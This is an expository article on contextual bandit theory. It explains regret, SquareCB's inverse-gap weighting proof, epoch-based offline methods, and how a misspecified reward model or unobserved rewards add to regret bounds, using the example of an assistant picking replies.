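# Regret bounds for contextual bandits when the reward model is wrong and the reward is not observed

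## What are contextual bandits, regret and a misspecified reward predictor?

A contextual bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice. In each round, a learner (here always an algorithm) observes a situation, picks one of a fixed number of actions and receives a reward for that action. It never observes the rewards that the other actions would have given. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. In the older multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler chooses among several machines with unknown odds. The contextual version gives the gambler some information about the circumstances before each pull. Engineers have used contextual bandit algorithms for work ranging from news recommendation to mobile health, according to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023).

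Much of that theory concerns regret, which is how much less reward a learner earns while finding out what works than it would have earned by choosing in the best possible way. The standard regret bounds assume that the learner's statistical model can represent the true rewards and that the learner sees the rewards. In practice, either assumption can fail.

### One round

In each round $t = 1, \dots, T$, the learner sees a context $x_t$, picks an action $a_t$ from $K$ options and observes a reward $r_t$, which here is 0 or 1. The learner may pick at random, with probabilities that depend on the context and on everything it has seen so far. In the monograph's recurring example, the learner is a doctor, the context is a patient's history and vital signs, the action is a treatment, and the reward is how well the patient does. The doctor sees how the patient responds to the chosen treatment but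 can only guess how the patient would have responded to the others.

In ordinary supervised learning, a label such as "cat" on a photograph shows which of the possible predictions would have been right. In a bandit problem, the learner gets data only about the actions it tries. Contextual bandits are still simpler than full reinforcement learning, because the learner does not need to plan for how its action in one round might affect the contexts of later rounds.

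*Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020) uses losses instead of rewards, where a loss can be read as one minus the reward, and lets an adversary choose the contexts. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) draws the contexts independently from a fixed, unknown distribution. In both papers, each pair of context $x$ and action $a$ has a mean reward $f^*(x,a)$ that stays the same over time and is unknown to the learner.

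We use one example throughout. An assistant program receives a user's question and chooses among $K = 4$ candidate replies. The reward is 1 if the reply satisfies the user and 0 otherwise. For one question, the context $x$, the four replies satisfy the user with probabilities 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which are the values of $f^*(x,a)$. Another question would have different probabilities, and a different reply might be the most likely to satisfy the user.

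### Regret

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every context. The best policy, $\pi^*$, picks the action with the highest mean reward in each context. Regret is the expected difference between what this policy earns and what the learner earns:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( f^*(x_t, \pi^*(x_t)) - f^*(x_t, a_t) \Big)\right]$$

If the assistant always sends the second reply, its regret grows by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 each round and reaches 500,000 after a million rounds. Picking uniformly at random is slightly better, adding 0.475 a round. Always sending the first reply adds no regret, even though one user in five is still dissatisfied, because the formula compares mean rewards, not individual outcomes.

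Regret compares the learner with a policy that knows the best reply to every question, which is a harder benchmark than the single reply that does best overall. Regret is used to analyse the algorithm, and the learner cannot compute it because that requires knowing $f^*$.

The most important property of regret is how it grows with $T$. If it grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per round, $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$, goes to zero, and in the long run the learner does about as well as the best policy. This is what theorists mean when they say that a bandit algorithm learns. If regret is proportional to $T$, the average settles at a positive number instead.

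A greedy rule can cause this lasting loss. Suppose the assistant tries each reply once and then always sends the one with the highest average so far. With probability 0.2, the first reply fails on its only trial and has an average of 0. The chance that at least one of the other three succeeds on its trial is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.433. A reply that has succeeded once keeps an average above 0 however often it fails afterwards, so in that case the assistant never sends the first reply again. Both events happen with probability about 0.087, and each later round then adds at least 0.5 to expected regret. Overall expected regret is therefore at least about $0.043\,T$, or 43,000 over a million rounds. Foster and Rakhlin make the same point in the monograph with two actions. They attribute the failure to partial feedback, since the greedy rule would be sound if the learner saw every action's reward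 in every round.

### How fast regret grows

It is a weak guarantee that average regret per round approaches zero. A regret of $T^{0.99}$ grows more slowly than $T$, so it satisfies this guarantee, yet it still averages 0.87 per round after a million rounds. Researchers therefore study the exact rate at which regret grows and have notation for it.

The statement $\mathrm{Reg}(T) = O(\sqrt{T})$ means that $\mathrm{Reg}(T) \le C\sqrt{T}$ for some constant $C$. Many textbooks require this only for large $T$, but *Beyond UCB* and *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) require it for every $T$. The symbol $\Omega$ gives a lower bound, so $\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \Omega(T)$ means that regret is at least some positive constant times $T$. A tilde, as in $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$, means that the bound omits logarithmic factors as well as constants.

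| Regret | Total at T = 10,000 | Total at T = 1,000,000 | Per round at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{T}$ | 100 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| $T^{2/3}$ | 464 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| $0.5\,T$ (always the second reply) | 5,000 | 500,000 | 0.5 |

In the example, the assistant would have a regret of 1,000 if it sent the second reply in 2,000 of a million rounds and the first reply in the rest. A regret of 10,000 corresponds to 20,000 such mistakes.

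Both of the slower rates come up often, and a bandit with a single context shows where they come from. One fix for the greedy rule's failure, called epsilon-greedy, is to send a random reply in a small fixed share of the rounds and the best-looking reply in the rest. With the share set well, the monograph's bound on its regret is of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Epsilon-greedy adds regret by trying the third and fourth replies long after the data have ruled them out. Methods that explore a reply only while its value remains in doubt reduce the order to $\sqrt{KT}$. For four replies and a million rounds, the two expressions are about 15,900 and 2,000. Every algorithm has regret of $\Omega(\sqrt{KT})$ on some problem, so no method can improve on the $\sqrt{KT}$ order in general.

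An $O$ bound is an upper limit, so an algorithm may do far better on a given problem. The hidden constant can also outweigh the rate. For example, $100\sqrt{T}$ exceeds $T^{2/3}$ until $T$ reaches $10^{12}$.

### Reward predictors, right and wrong

The rates so far apply to a single question asked over and over, but real contexts rarely repeat. One could run a separate bandit algorithm for each distinct question, but the regret bound for $n$ questions then grows like $\sqrt{nKT}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 questions, four replies and a million rounds, that is 200,000, a hundred times the figure for one question. The bound is so much larger because each question comes up only about a hundred times, and what the assistant learns from one does not help with the others.

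To apply experience from one context to another, the learner uses a reward predictor, a function $f(x,a)$ that estimates the mean reward $f^*(x,a)$, including in contexts the learner has not seen. The learner chooses this function from a function class $F$ that the designer fixes in advance, such as all linear functions of certain features or all functions that a given neural network can compute as its weights vary. A common method is least squares, which selects the function with the smallest total squared error on the rewards observed so far.

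Realizability is the assumption that $f^*$ is one of the candidates in $F$. When it holds, statisticians call the model well-specified. The learner doesn't start out knowing which candidate is $f^*$, so it can still make bad predictions early on, but with enough suitable data it will find $f^*$.

A misspecified class is one that does not contain $f^*$. For example, suppose the context is a user's expertise, a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and a long technical reply satisfies the user with probability $0.2 + 2.4\,x(1-x)$. This probability is 0.2 for a beginner, 0.8 for a half-expert, and 0.2 again for a specialist, who already knows the material. If $F$ contains only straight lines and users are spread evenly over the scale, the least-squares line ends up flat at 0.6. More data does not remove the error, because no straight line can match the curve.

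Whether this error reduces the reward depends on the alternatives. Suppose the alternative is a short reply that satisfies each user with probability 0.55. A learner that uses its line sends the long reply to every user, because 0.6 is higher than 0.55, and it loses up to 0.35 per round for users at either end of the scale. The average loss over all users is about 0.058 per round, or 58,000 over a million rounds. If the short reply satisfied each user with probability only 0.1, the same wrong line would cause no loss.

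The learner's predictions can thus be wrong because of too little data, an error that shrinks with time, or because of misspecification, an error that does not. The misspecification level $\varepsilon$ is the distance from the true mean reward to the closest function in the class. In the picture, $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 when measured by the largest gap along the curve and about 0.18 when measured by the root-mean-square gap, and bounds exist for both measures. Foster and colleagues remark that exact realizability does not typically hold in practice, so $\varepsilon$ is usually above zero.

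When the class is wrong, regret also depends on which policy the learner is compared with. The true best policy switches twice as expertise rises, from the short reply to the long one and back, but a policy that compares two straight lines can switch only once. Even the best policy in the class therefore loses about 0.029 a round, half of what the trusting learner loses. Some papers measure regret only against this best-in-class policy, which leaves out the loss caused by the class itself. Foster and colleagues measure it against the true best policy, as the formula above does.

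### When a remark takes the place of the reward

So far, the assistant has known after each reply whether the user was satisfied. It could ask for a rating, but Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, point out that asking can be disruptive. Instead, the assistant sees the user's next message. This is indirect feedback, a signal $y$ that depends on the reward and that the learner sees in its place. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks whether water is wet, wants a yes or a no, receives a full sentence, and replies, "I said YES or NO only." A human reader can tell that the reward was 0, although the message doesn't state it. Other messages are harder to interpret. The user's satisfaction exists only in the user's own judgment, as *UPSHIFT* (2026) puts it, and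 a follow-up may simply continue the task. When Liu and colleagues labelled conversations from a public site where people compare chatbots, they found no feedback on the first reply in 31 of 74 second messages, and praise was rare throughout.

Only the last step of the protocol changes. After picking $a_t$, the learner observes $y_t$ instead of $r_t$. Zhang and colleagues call this setting interaction-grounded learning, in which the learner also does not know in advance how the feedback depends on the reward. Regret is still computed from the hidden rewards with the same formula. An assistant that always sends the second reply still loses 0.5 per round, but after a million rounds its records contain only remarks and no rewards.

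## How is regret bounded when the reward predictor is correct?

Suppose that $F$ contains the true mean reward $f^*$ and that the learner sees the reward of every action it plays. The learner can then estimate $f^*$ by regression, but accurate predictions alone do not keep regret low. A greedy assistant that keeps choosing the second reply predicts that reply's reward more and more accurately but never finds out that the first reply is better. To bound regret, the learner needs an exploration rule that prevents this.

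Foster and Rakhlin gave such a rule in *Beyond UCB*, as part of their SquareCB algorithm. Their proof shows that expected regret in any round can be high only if γ is small or the prediction errors are large on actions the learner is likely to play. It then uses realizability to limit the total of those errors and sums over the rounds.

### The algorithm

SquareCB gets its predictions from an online regression oracle, a subroutine that predicts the reward of an action before the learner observes it. Write $\hat f_t(x,a)$ for the oracle's prediction in round $t$. The oracle must satisfy

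$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat f_t(x_t,a_t)-r_t\big)^2-\min_{f\in F}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(f(x_t,a_t)-r_t\big)^2\le \mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}$$

for every sequence of contexts, actions and rewards, including sequences in which early rewards influence later actions. That last condition matters because SquareCB's own choices depend on what the oracle has learned so far.

For a finite class $F$ of candidate functions, a version of the exponential weights algorithm has $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}$ of at most $2\log|F|$, where $|F|$ is the number of candidates and the logarithm is natural. The algorithm gives each candidate a weight that falls exponentially with the candidate's past squared error, and bases its prediction on the weighted candidates. With a thousand candidates, the bound is 13.8, regardless of the number of rounds.

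In each round, SquareCB asks the oracle for a prediction for each of the $K$ actions. Let $b$ be the action with the highest prediction. The learner plays every other action with probability

$$p_t(a)=\frac{1}{K+\gamma\big(\hat f_t(x_t,b)-\hat f_t(x_t,a)\big)}$$

and plays $b$ with the probability that remains. It then observes the reward and passes the context, action and reward to the oracle. This is inverse-gap weighting, which Naoki Abe and Philip Long proposed in 1999 for linear models. Foster and Rakhlin's advance was to show that it works with any function class for which a good regression oracle exists.

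At $\gamma = 0$ the rule picks uniformly at random, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the greedy rule. The table gives the probabilities for the four replies at $\gamma = 20$, first with exact predictions and then with predictions that are too low for the first reply and too high for the second.

| Reply | True mean reward | Probability with exact predictions | Wrong prediction | Probability with wrong predictions |
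|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.817 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.071 | 0.6 | 0.690 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.1 | 0.071 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.1 | 0.071 |

With exact predictions, for example, the second reply's predicted reward is 0.5 below the first's, so the assistant sends it with probability 1/(4 + 20 × 0.5) = 1/14. With the wrong predictions, the assistant mostly sends the second reply, but it still sends the first in one round in six, which gives it the data that will correct the mistake.

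### Step 1: prediction error limits regret in each round

Fix a round and drop $t$ and $x_t$ from the notation. Let $a^*$ be the best action. Inverse-gap weighting guarantees that

$$\underbrace{\sum_a p(a)\big(f^*(a^*)-f^*(a)\big)}_{\text{expected regret}}\;\le\;\frac{2K}{\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{4}\underbrace{\sum_a p(a)\big(\hat f(a)-f^*(a)\big)^2}_{\text{expected squared error}}$$

With exact predictions, the table's probabilities give an expected regret of 0.114, below the limit of 8/20 = 0.4. With the wrong predictions, the expected regret is 0.445 and the expected squared error is 0.077, which raises the limit to 0.4 + 5 × 0.077 = 0.786.

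To see why the inequality holds, let $u_a=\hat f(b)-\hat f(a)$ be the predicted shortfall of action $a$. Rearranging terms splits the expected regret exactly into three parts:

$$\sum_a p(a)\,u_a\;+\;\sum_{a\ne a^*}p(a)\big(\hat f(a)-f^*(a)\big)\;+\;\Big[(1-p(a^*))\big(f^*(a^*)-\hat f(a^*)\big)-u_{a^*}\Big]$$

The first sum is the regret that exploration would add if the predictions were right. An action with a lower predicted reward would add more regret each time it is played, but the learner plays it less often. Each action other than $b$ therefore contributes $u_a/(K+\gamma u_a)$, which is less than $1/\gamma$, so the sum is at most $(K-1)/\gamma$.

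The middle sum is the loss from overrating actions that the learner plays. Any number $z$ satisfies $z\le\frac{\gamma}{4}z^2+\frac{1}{\gamma}$, because the right side minus the left is $\frac{\gamma}{4}(z-\frac{2}{\gamma})^2$, which is never negative. Applying this to each error bounds the sum by $\gamma/4$ times the expected squared error on these actions, plus $1/\gamma$.

The bracket covers the danger that sank the greedy rule, an underrated best action. If the learner rarely plays $a^*$, a large error there adds little to the expected squared error, so the error could persist. The same argument with squares limits the bracket to

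$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,p(a^*)\big(\hat f(a^*)-f^*(a^*)\big)^2+\frac{1}{\gamma\,p(a^*)}-u_{a^*}$$

and the middle term is enormous when $p(a^*)$ is tiny. But inverse-gap weighting sets $1/p(a^*)=K+\gamma u_{a^*}$ whenever $a^*$ is not the best-looking action. The middle term then equals $K/\gamma+u_{a^*}$, and subtracting $u_{a^*}$ leaves $K/\gamma$. If $a^*$ is already the best-looking action, then $u_{a^*}=0$ and its probability is at least $1/K$, which gives $K/\gamma$ again. Adding the leftovers, $(K-1)/\gamma+1/\gamma+K/\gamma$, gives $2K/\gamma$.

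Epsilon-greedy also limits $1/p(a^*)$, but its regret bound is worse. In their monograph, Foster and Rakhlin pair it with the same kind of oracle and obtain a bound of $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ times the cube root of the oracle's total squared error.

The inequality holds for any predictions and any true rewards, whatever the function class. If the predictions stay bad, it permits regret to stay high. The proof uses realizability only to bound the prediction error.

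### Step 2: realizability limits the prediction error

The oracle's guarantee concerns the distance between its predictions and the observed rewards, while the inequality above uses their distance from $f^*$. If the assistant sends only the first reply for a million rounds, even $f^*$ has a total squared error of about 160,000, because it predicts 0.8 and each reward is 0 or 1. The guarantee is still useful because it compares the oracle's error with that of the best function in $F$, and the same noise contributes to both.

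Write the reward as $r_t=f^*(x_t,a_t)+\xi_t$, where the noise $\xi_t$ has mean zero given the context, the action and the past. Expanding the squares gives

$$\big(\hat f_t-r_t\big)^2-\big(f^*-r_t\big)^2=\big(\hat f_t-f^*\big)^2-2\,\xi_t\big(\hat f_t-f^*\big)$$

with every function taken at $(x_t,a_t)$. The oracle fixes its prediction before the noise arrives, so the last term averages to zero. Suppose the oracle predicts 0.5 for the first reply. When the user is satisfied, its squared error exceeds that of $f^*$ by 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. When the user is dissatisfied, its squared error is smaller than that of $f^*$ by 0.39. The average difference is 0.8 × 0.21 − 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.09, which is exactly the squared distance between 0.5 and 0.8.

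Summed over rounds, the expected squared distance from the oracle to $f^*$ therefore equals the expected gap between their total squared errors on the rewards. Because $f^*$ belongs to $F$, its total error is at least as large as that of the best function in $F$. The gap between the oracle and $f^*$ is thus no larger than the gap between the oracle and that best function, which the guarantee limits to $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}$:

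$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a p_t(a)\big(\hat f_t(x_t,a)-f^*(x_t,a)\big)^2\right]\le \mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}$$

The inner sum runs over all the actions, although the oracle receives a reward for only one. Because the learner draws $a_t$ from $p_t$, the expected error on the action it plays equals this weighted average. The oracle may be badly wrong about an action with a small probability, since that action has little weight in the average, but Step 1 already allows for this.

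With a thousand candidates, the limit for the whole run is 13.8. An oracle that was wrong by 0.3 in every round on the replies the assistant sent, as in the table, would exceed that limit after about 150 rounds.

### Step 3: summing over rounds

Adding the per-round inequality over $T$ rounds and inserting the limit on squared error gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le\frac{2KT}{\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{4}\,\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}$$

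A larger $\gamma$ lowers the cost of exploration but makes prediction errors more expensive. The two terms are equal at $\gamma=\sqrt{8KT/\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}}$, which minimises the sum and gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le\sqrt{2\,K\,T\,\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}}$$

For four replies, a million rounds and a thousand candidate functions, $\gamma$ is about 1,520 and the bound is about 10,500, or 0.0105 a round. The bound does not depend on the number of distinct questions, whereas separate bandits for 10,000 questions gave a figure of 200,000. Part of the 10,500 comes from SquareCB's exploration. Even if the oracle's predictions were exact in every round, trying the three worse replies would still leave a regret of about 2,000 at this $\gamma$.

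The bound grows slowly with the size of a finite class but can be much larger for other classes. The table uses oracle guarantees that Foster and Rakhlin list in *Beyond UCB*. The last row sets an unspecified constant to 1.

| Function class | $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}$ at T = 1,000,000 | Regret bound for four actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 candidates | 13.8 | 10,500 |
| 1,000,000 candidates | 27.6 | 14,900 |
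| Linear functions of 10 features, $d\log(T/d)$ | 115 | 30,300 |
| Linear functions of any number of features, $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 | 89,400 |

In the last row, $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}$ grows like $\sqrt{T}$, so regret grows like $T^{3/4}$. SquareCB's regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms, only when the regression problem is easy enough for $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}$ to grow roughly logarithmically. For some richer classes, including certain neural networks with bounded weights, Foster and Rakhlin show that $T^{3/4}$ is the best possible rate up to logarithms, so the slower rate is due to the class and not to SquareCB.

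These figures limit expected regret. The theorem in *Beyond UCB* covers the rewards actually received and holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, which requires larger constants:

$$4\sqrt{KT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}}+8\sqrt{KT\log(2/\delta)}$$

With a thousand candidates and 99% confidence, this comes to about 66,600. The rate is the same, but the guarantee is more than six times weaker.

With a single context, some algorithms have regret that grows only like $\log T$ when the best action has a much higher expected reward than the others, as the first reply does here. Foster and Rakhlin prove that this does not extend to general function classes. For every $T$, they construct a class of at most $\sqrt{2T}$ functions on which any algorithm has expected regret of at least $\sqrt{T}/16$ in some problem, even though the rewards have no noise and the better of two actions always earns over 0.25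 more than the other.

### Confidence sets for linear models

SquareCB explores by randomising. An older approach keeps a set of all the functions that remain plausible given the data and plays the action with the highest predicted reward under any of them. If the set contains $f^*$, that highest prediction is at least the true value of the best action. The regret in that round is then at most the width of the chosen action's confidence interval, which is the range of values the plausible functions give it. A round with large regret therefore also gives the learner data on an action whose reward was uncertain.

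This works well in a linear model, where $f^*(x,a)$ is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the context and action. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) builds the set as an ellipsoid around a regularised least-squares estimate of the weights. Each observation shrinks the ellipsoid in the direction of the features just tried. There are only $d$ independent directions, so the squared widths, measured relative to the ellipsoid's radius, add up to order $d\log T$ over $T$ rounds. The squared radius is also of order $d\log T$. Together these give regret of order $d\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms.

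That rate does not depend on the number of actions, whereas SquareCB's bound for linear models is of order $\sqrt{dKT}$, again ignoring logarithms. *Meta-learning with Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2020) restates the ellipsoid method's bound with its constants. For ten features, a million rounds, 99% confidence, rewards of 0 or 1, weights and features of length at most 1, and a regularisation parameter of 1, the bound is about 282,000. SquareCB's high-probability bound is about 123,000 for four actions and grows with $\sqrt{K}$, so the ellipsoid method has the better guarantee from 22 actions upwards. Actual regret may be far below either figure.

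Optimism can fail outside linear models. In an example from Foster and Rakhlin's monograph, there are $N$ contexts and two actions, and the good action always has reward 0.5 while the bad one has reward 0. The class contains this true reward function and $N$ false ones. Each false function differs from the true one in a single context, where it predicts reward 1 for the bad action and 0 for the good one. Data from other contexts cannot rule that function out, so the optimistic learner tries the bad action the first time it meets each context. With 10,000 contexts, each appearing once, its regret is 5,000. SquareCB's bound on expected regret for the same problem is about 860, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, which is 10,001.

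### Offline regression in epochs

SquareCB's main practical drawback is that it needs an online oracle, which must handle any sequence of data and update every round. Efficient algorithms with this guarantee exist only for certain function classes. An offline oracle solves an easier problem, since it takes a batch of data and returns one function with a small squared error, as ordinary least squares does. *Beyond UCB* left open whether an offline oracle could give the same regret.

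*Bypassing the Monster* (Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2020) introduced FALCON, an algorithm that divides the rounds into epochs that double in length. At the start of each epoch, FALCON fits a function to all the past data by least squares, then uses it with the inverse-gap weighting rule for the whole epoch. It raises the rule's parameter $\gamma$ each epoch, roughly as the square root of the amount of data. For a finite class $F$ and a fixed confidence level, its regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\log(|F|\log T)}$. Over a million rounds, FALCON needs about 20 least-squares fits, while an online oracle needs a million updates. If the learner knows $T$ in advance, a different schedule needs only five fits.

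FALCON requires contexts to be drawn independently from a fixed distribution, while SquareCB allows an adversary to choose them. FALCON's proof is also harder, because a least-squares fit is accurate on average over the contexts and actions in its training data, but the learner then chooses actions with a new rule. Simchi-Levi and Xu must therefore show coverage, meaning that earlier epochs tried the actions favoured by later policies often enough. Inverse-gap weighting provides coverage because it lowers an action's probability only in proportion to the action's predicted shortfall.

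Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, connect the two proofs, which for several years seemed to have little in common beyond this rule. They define a condition on the learner's action probabilities that combines low predicted regret with good coverage, and show that probabilities satisfying it also satisfy a per-round inequality like SquareCB's, up to smaller terms. Their framework extends the epoch method to large action sets.

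### What the proof used

The SquareCB proof relies on three facts about the data and the function class, but only in Step 2. Zhang and colleagues can therefore reuse Step 1 when the oracle's labels are proxy rewards computed from feedback.

1. The class $F$ contains $f^*$. The proof uses this when it replaces the total squared error of the best function in $F$ with that of $f^*$. Under misspecification this step can fail, and the bound gains a term proportional to $T$.

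2. The label given to the oracle is the true mean reward plus noise with mean zero. This makes the cross term $2\xi_t(\hat f_t-f^*)$ vanish on average. Suppose the labels for the second reply were 0.6 too high on average. An oracle that fitted them well would predict 0.9 for that reply and still 0.8 for the first, and the assistant would come to prefer the wrong one.

3. The label belongs to the action played. The proof uses this when it equates the expected error on $a_t$ with the average over $p_t$. If a logging fault attached each reward to the reply sent one round earlier, the oracle could meet its guarantee on the recorded data while its predictions for a reply reflected how well the next reply did.

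## How much regret does a misspecified reward predictor add?

The term that misspecification adds to SquareCB's regret bound is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{K}\,T$, as Foster and Rakhlin proved, where $\varepsilon$ is the misspecification level.

The factor $\varepsilon$ arises because even the best function in $F$ can overrate one action by up to $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best action by up to $\varepsilon$. Someone who knew this function and always played its highest-rated action would therefore lose at most $2\varepsilon$ a round. The factor $\sqrt{K}$ arises because the learner has to find a good function from bandit data. For linear models with $d$ features, $\sqrt{d}$ can replace $\sqrt{K}$. Researchers have disagreed about what the lower bounds behind these factors mean.

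### Three measures of misspecification

Suppose the assistant has four replies, each written for one of four topics. A reply that matches the topic of the question satisfies the user with probability 0.8, and any other reply never does. The designer has chosen a class $F$ of functions that ignore the question, so each function assigns one fixed number to each reply.

Foster and Rakhlin use the worst-case distance over all contexts and actions:

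$$\varepsilon_\infty=\min_{f\in F}\;\max_{x,a}\;\big|f(x,a)-f^*(x,a)\big|$$

The best choice in the example is to predict 0.4 for every reply, which is wrong by 0.4 everywhere. A single odd context can determine this measure, even if it is a question no user ever asks.

Foster and colleagues average over the contexts that the learner actually meets:

$$\varepsilon_T=\min_{f\in F}\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a\big(f(x_t,a)-f^*(x_t,a)\big)^2\right)^{1/2}$$

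This measure still takes the largest error over actions within each round, but it never exceeds the worst-case distance. If every question is about the first topic, a function that predicts 0.8 for the first reply and 0 for the others is exact, so $\varepsilon_T$ is 0.

Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, average over actions as well. They assume that contexts come from a fixed distribution and define

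$$B=\max_{p}\;\min_{f\in F}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p(\cdot|x)}\Big[\big(f(x,a)-f^*(x,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $p$ ranges over the rules for picking actions that a learner could build from $F$, meaning rules whose probabilities depend on the context only through the predictions of some function in $F$. Inverse-gap weighting is such a rule. Because $B$ is a squared distance, $\sqrt{B}$ is comparable to the other two measures. In the example, a rule built from $F$ cannot depend on the topic, so it picks replies with the same probabilities for everyone. If the topics are equally common, the best constant prediction for each reply is its average reward of 0.2. The mean squared error is then 0.12, and $\sqrt{B}$ is about 0.35.

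| Measure | Four topics, equally common | First topic 90%, second 10% | First topic only | 100 topics and 100 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case, $\varepsilon_\infty$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average on the sequence, $\varepsilon_T$ | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Root of mean squared distance, $\sqrt{B}$ | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.08 |

With 100 topics, a given reply is off topic 99% of the time, so a constant prediction close to 0 is nearly always right. The average over actions gives little weight to the one on-topic reply in each round. A bound of order $\sqrt{KB}\,T$ is therefore stronger than one of order $\varepsilon_\infty\sqrt{K}\,T$, although the two look alike.

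Squaring also changes how much rare failures count. Suppose a class is exact except in 100 rounds out of a million, where it is wrong by 1. The worst-case distance is 1, but $\varepsilon_T$ is only $\sqrt{100/1{,}000{,}000}=0.01$. Foster and colleagues point out that their bound therefore also covers data in which an adversary has corrupted $C$ rounds, with extra regret of order $\sqrt{CT}$ when the number of actions is fixed. Here that is 10,000, while the extra regret of algorithms designed for corrupted data is typically of order $C$, or 100.

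### Where the extra term comes from

The derivation uses the worst-case measure, written simply as $\varepsilon$. Let $\bar f$ be the function in $F$ that attains it. For the best action $a^*$ and any other action $a$,

$$f^*(x,a^*)-f^*(x,a)\;\le\;\bar f(x,a^*)-\bar f(x,a)+2\varepsilon$$

so replacing the true rewards with $\bar f$ changes the regret by at most $2\varepsilon T$ in total. The per-round inequality for inverse-gap weighting holds for any rewards whatsoever, and it applies to $\bar f$ as if $\bar f$ were the truth. What remains is to bound the squared distance between the oracle's predictions and $\bar f$.

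The reward is now $r_t=\bar f(x_t,a_t)+b_t+\xi_t$, where $\xi_t$ is the same noise as under realizability and $b_t$ is the misfit of $\bar f$, a systematic error of at most $\varepsilon$ in size. Expanding the squares gives

$$(\hat f_t-r_t)^2-(\bar f-r_t)^2=(\hat f_t-\bar f)^2-2\,\xi_t(\hat f_t-\bar f)-2\,b_t(\hat f_t-\bar f)$$

The noise term averages to zero as before, but the misfit term does not. Suppose a reply satisfies 55% of users and $\bar f$ predicts 0.50. An oracle that predicts 0.60 is equally far from the truth, so it has the same average squared error as $\bar f$. The oracle can therefore stay 0.10 away from $\bar f$ in every round without using any of the excess squared error that $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}$ allows.

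To control the misfit term, Foster and Rakhlin use the inequality $2bz\le 2b^2+\tfrac12z^2$, which holds because the right side minus the left is $\tfrac12(z-2b)^2$. With $z=\hat f_t-\bar f$, this adds at most $2\varepsilon^2$ per round plus half of the squared distance they are trying to bound. Moving that half to the other side gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat f_t(x_t,a_t)-\bar f(x_t,a_t)\big)^2\right]\le 2\,\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}+4\varepsilon^2T$$

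Summing the per-round inequality and inserting this limit yields

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le\frac{2KT}{\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{2}\big(\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}+2\varepsilon^2T\big)+2\varepsilon T$$

The best choice is $\gamma=2\sqrt{KT/(\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}+2\varepsilon^2T)}$, and the bound becomes

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le 2\sqrt{KT\big(\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}+2\varepsilon^2T\big)}+2\varepsilon T\;\le\;2\sqrt{KT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}}+5\,\varepsilon\sqrt{K}\,T$$

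The squared error grows by order $\varepsilon^2T$. Multiplying this by $KT$ and taking the square root produces $\varepsilon\sqrt{K}\,T$.

The table evaluates the middle expression for four replies and a thousand candidate functions.

| Rounds | Bound with ε = 0 | Bound with ε = 0.01 | Per round with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,490 | 1,790 | 0.179 |
| 100,000 | 4,700 | 9,360 | 0.094 |
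| 1,000,000 | 14,900 | 78,500 | 0.078 |
| 10,000,000 | 47,000 | 768,000 | 0.077 |

With $\varepsilon=0$ and a million rounds, the direct proof gave a bound of 10,500. The difference comes from discarding half of the squared distance. Misspecification matters little at first because the learner's errors from limited data are larger. After about 69,000 rounds, $2\varepsilon^2T$ exceeds $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}$, and the per-round bound soon levels off near 0.077.

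The learner needs to know $\varepsilon$ to choose this $\gamma$, though later algorithms remove this requirement. As $T$ grows, the best $\gamma$ approaches $\sqrt{2K}/\varepsilon$, or about 283 in the example, so SquareCB keeps exploring at a roughly constant rate. A designer who wrongly assumed realizability would let $\gamma$ grow like $\sqrt{T}$, which would make the term $\gamma\varepsilon^2T$ grow like $T^{3/2}$. The bound would be about 142,000 after a million rounds, and by a hundred million rounds it would exceed $T$ and guarantee nothing.

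The same argument works with the average measure because it uses only the total misfit and the total squared misfit over the rounds played. Since an average never exceeds the corresponding root-mean-square, $\varepsilon_T$ bounds both, so Foster and colleagues state the bound with $\varepsilon_T$ in place of $\varepsilon$. Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead use a modified version of FALCON to get a bound of order $\sqrt{KB}\,T$.
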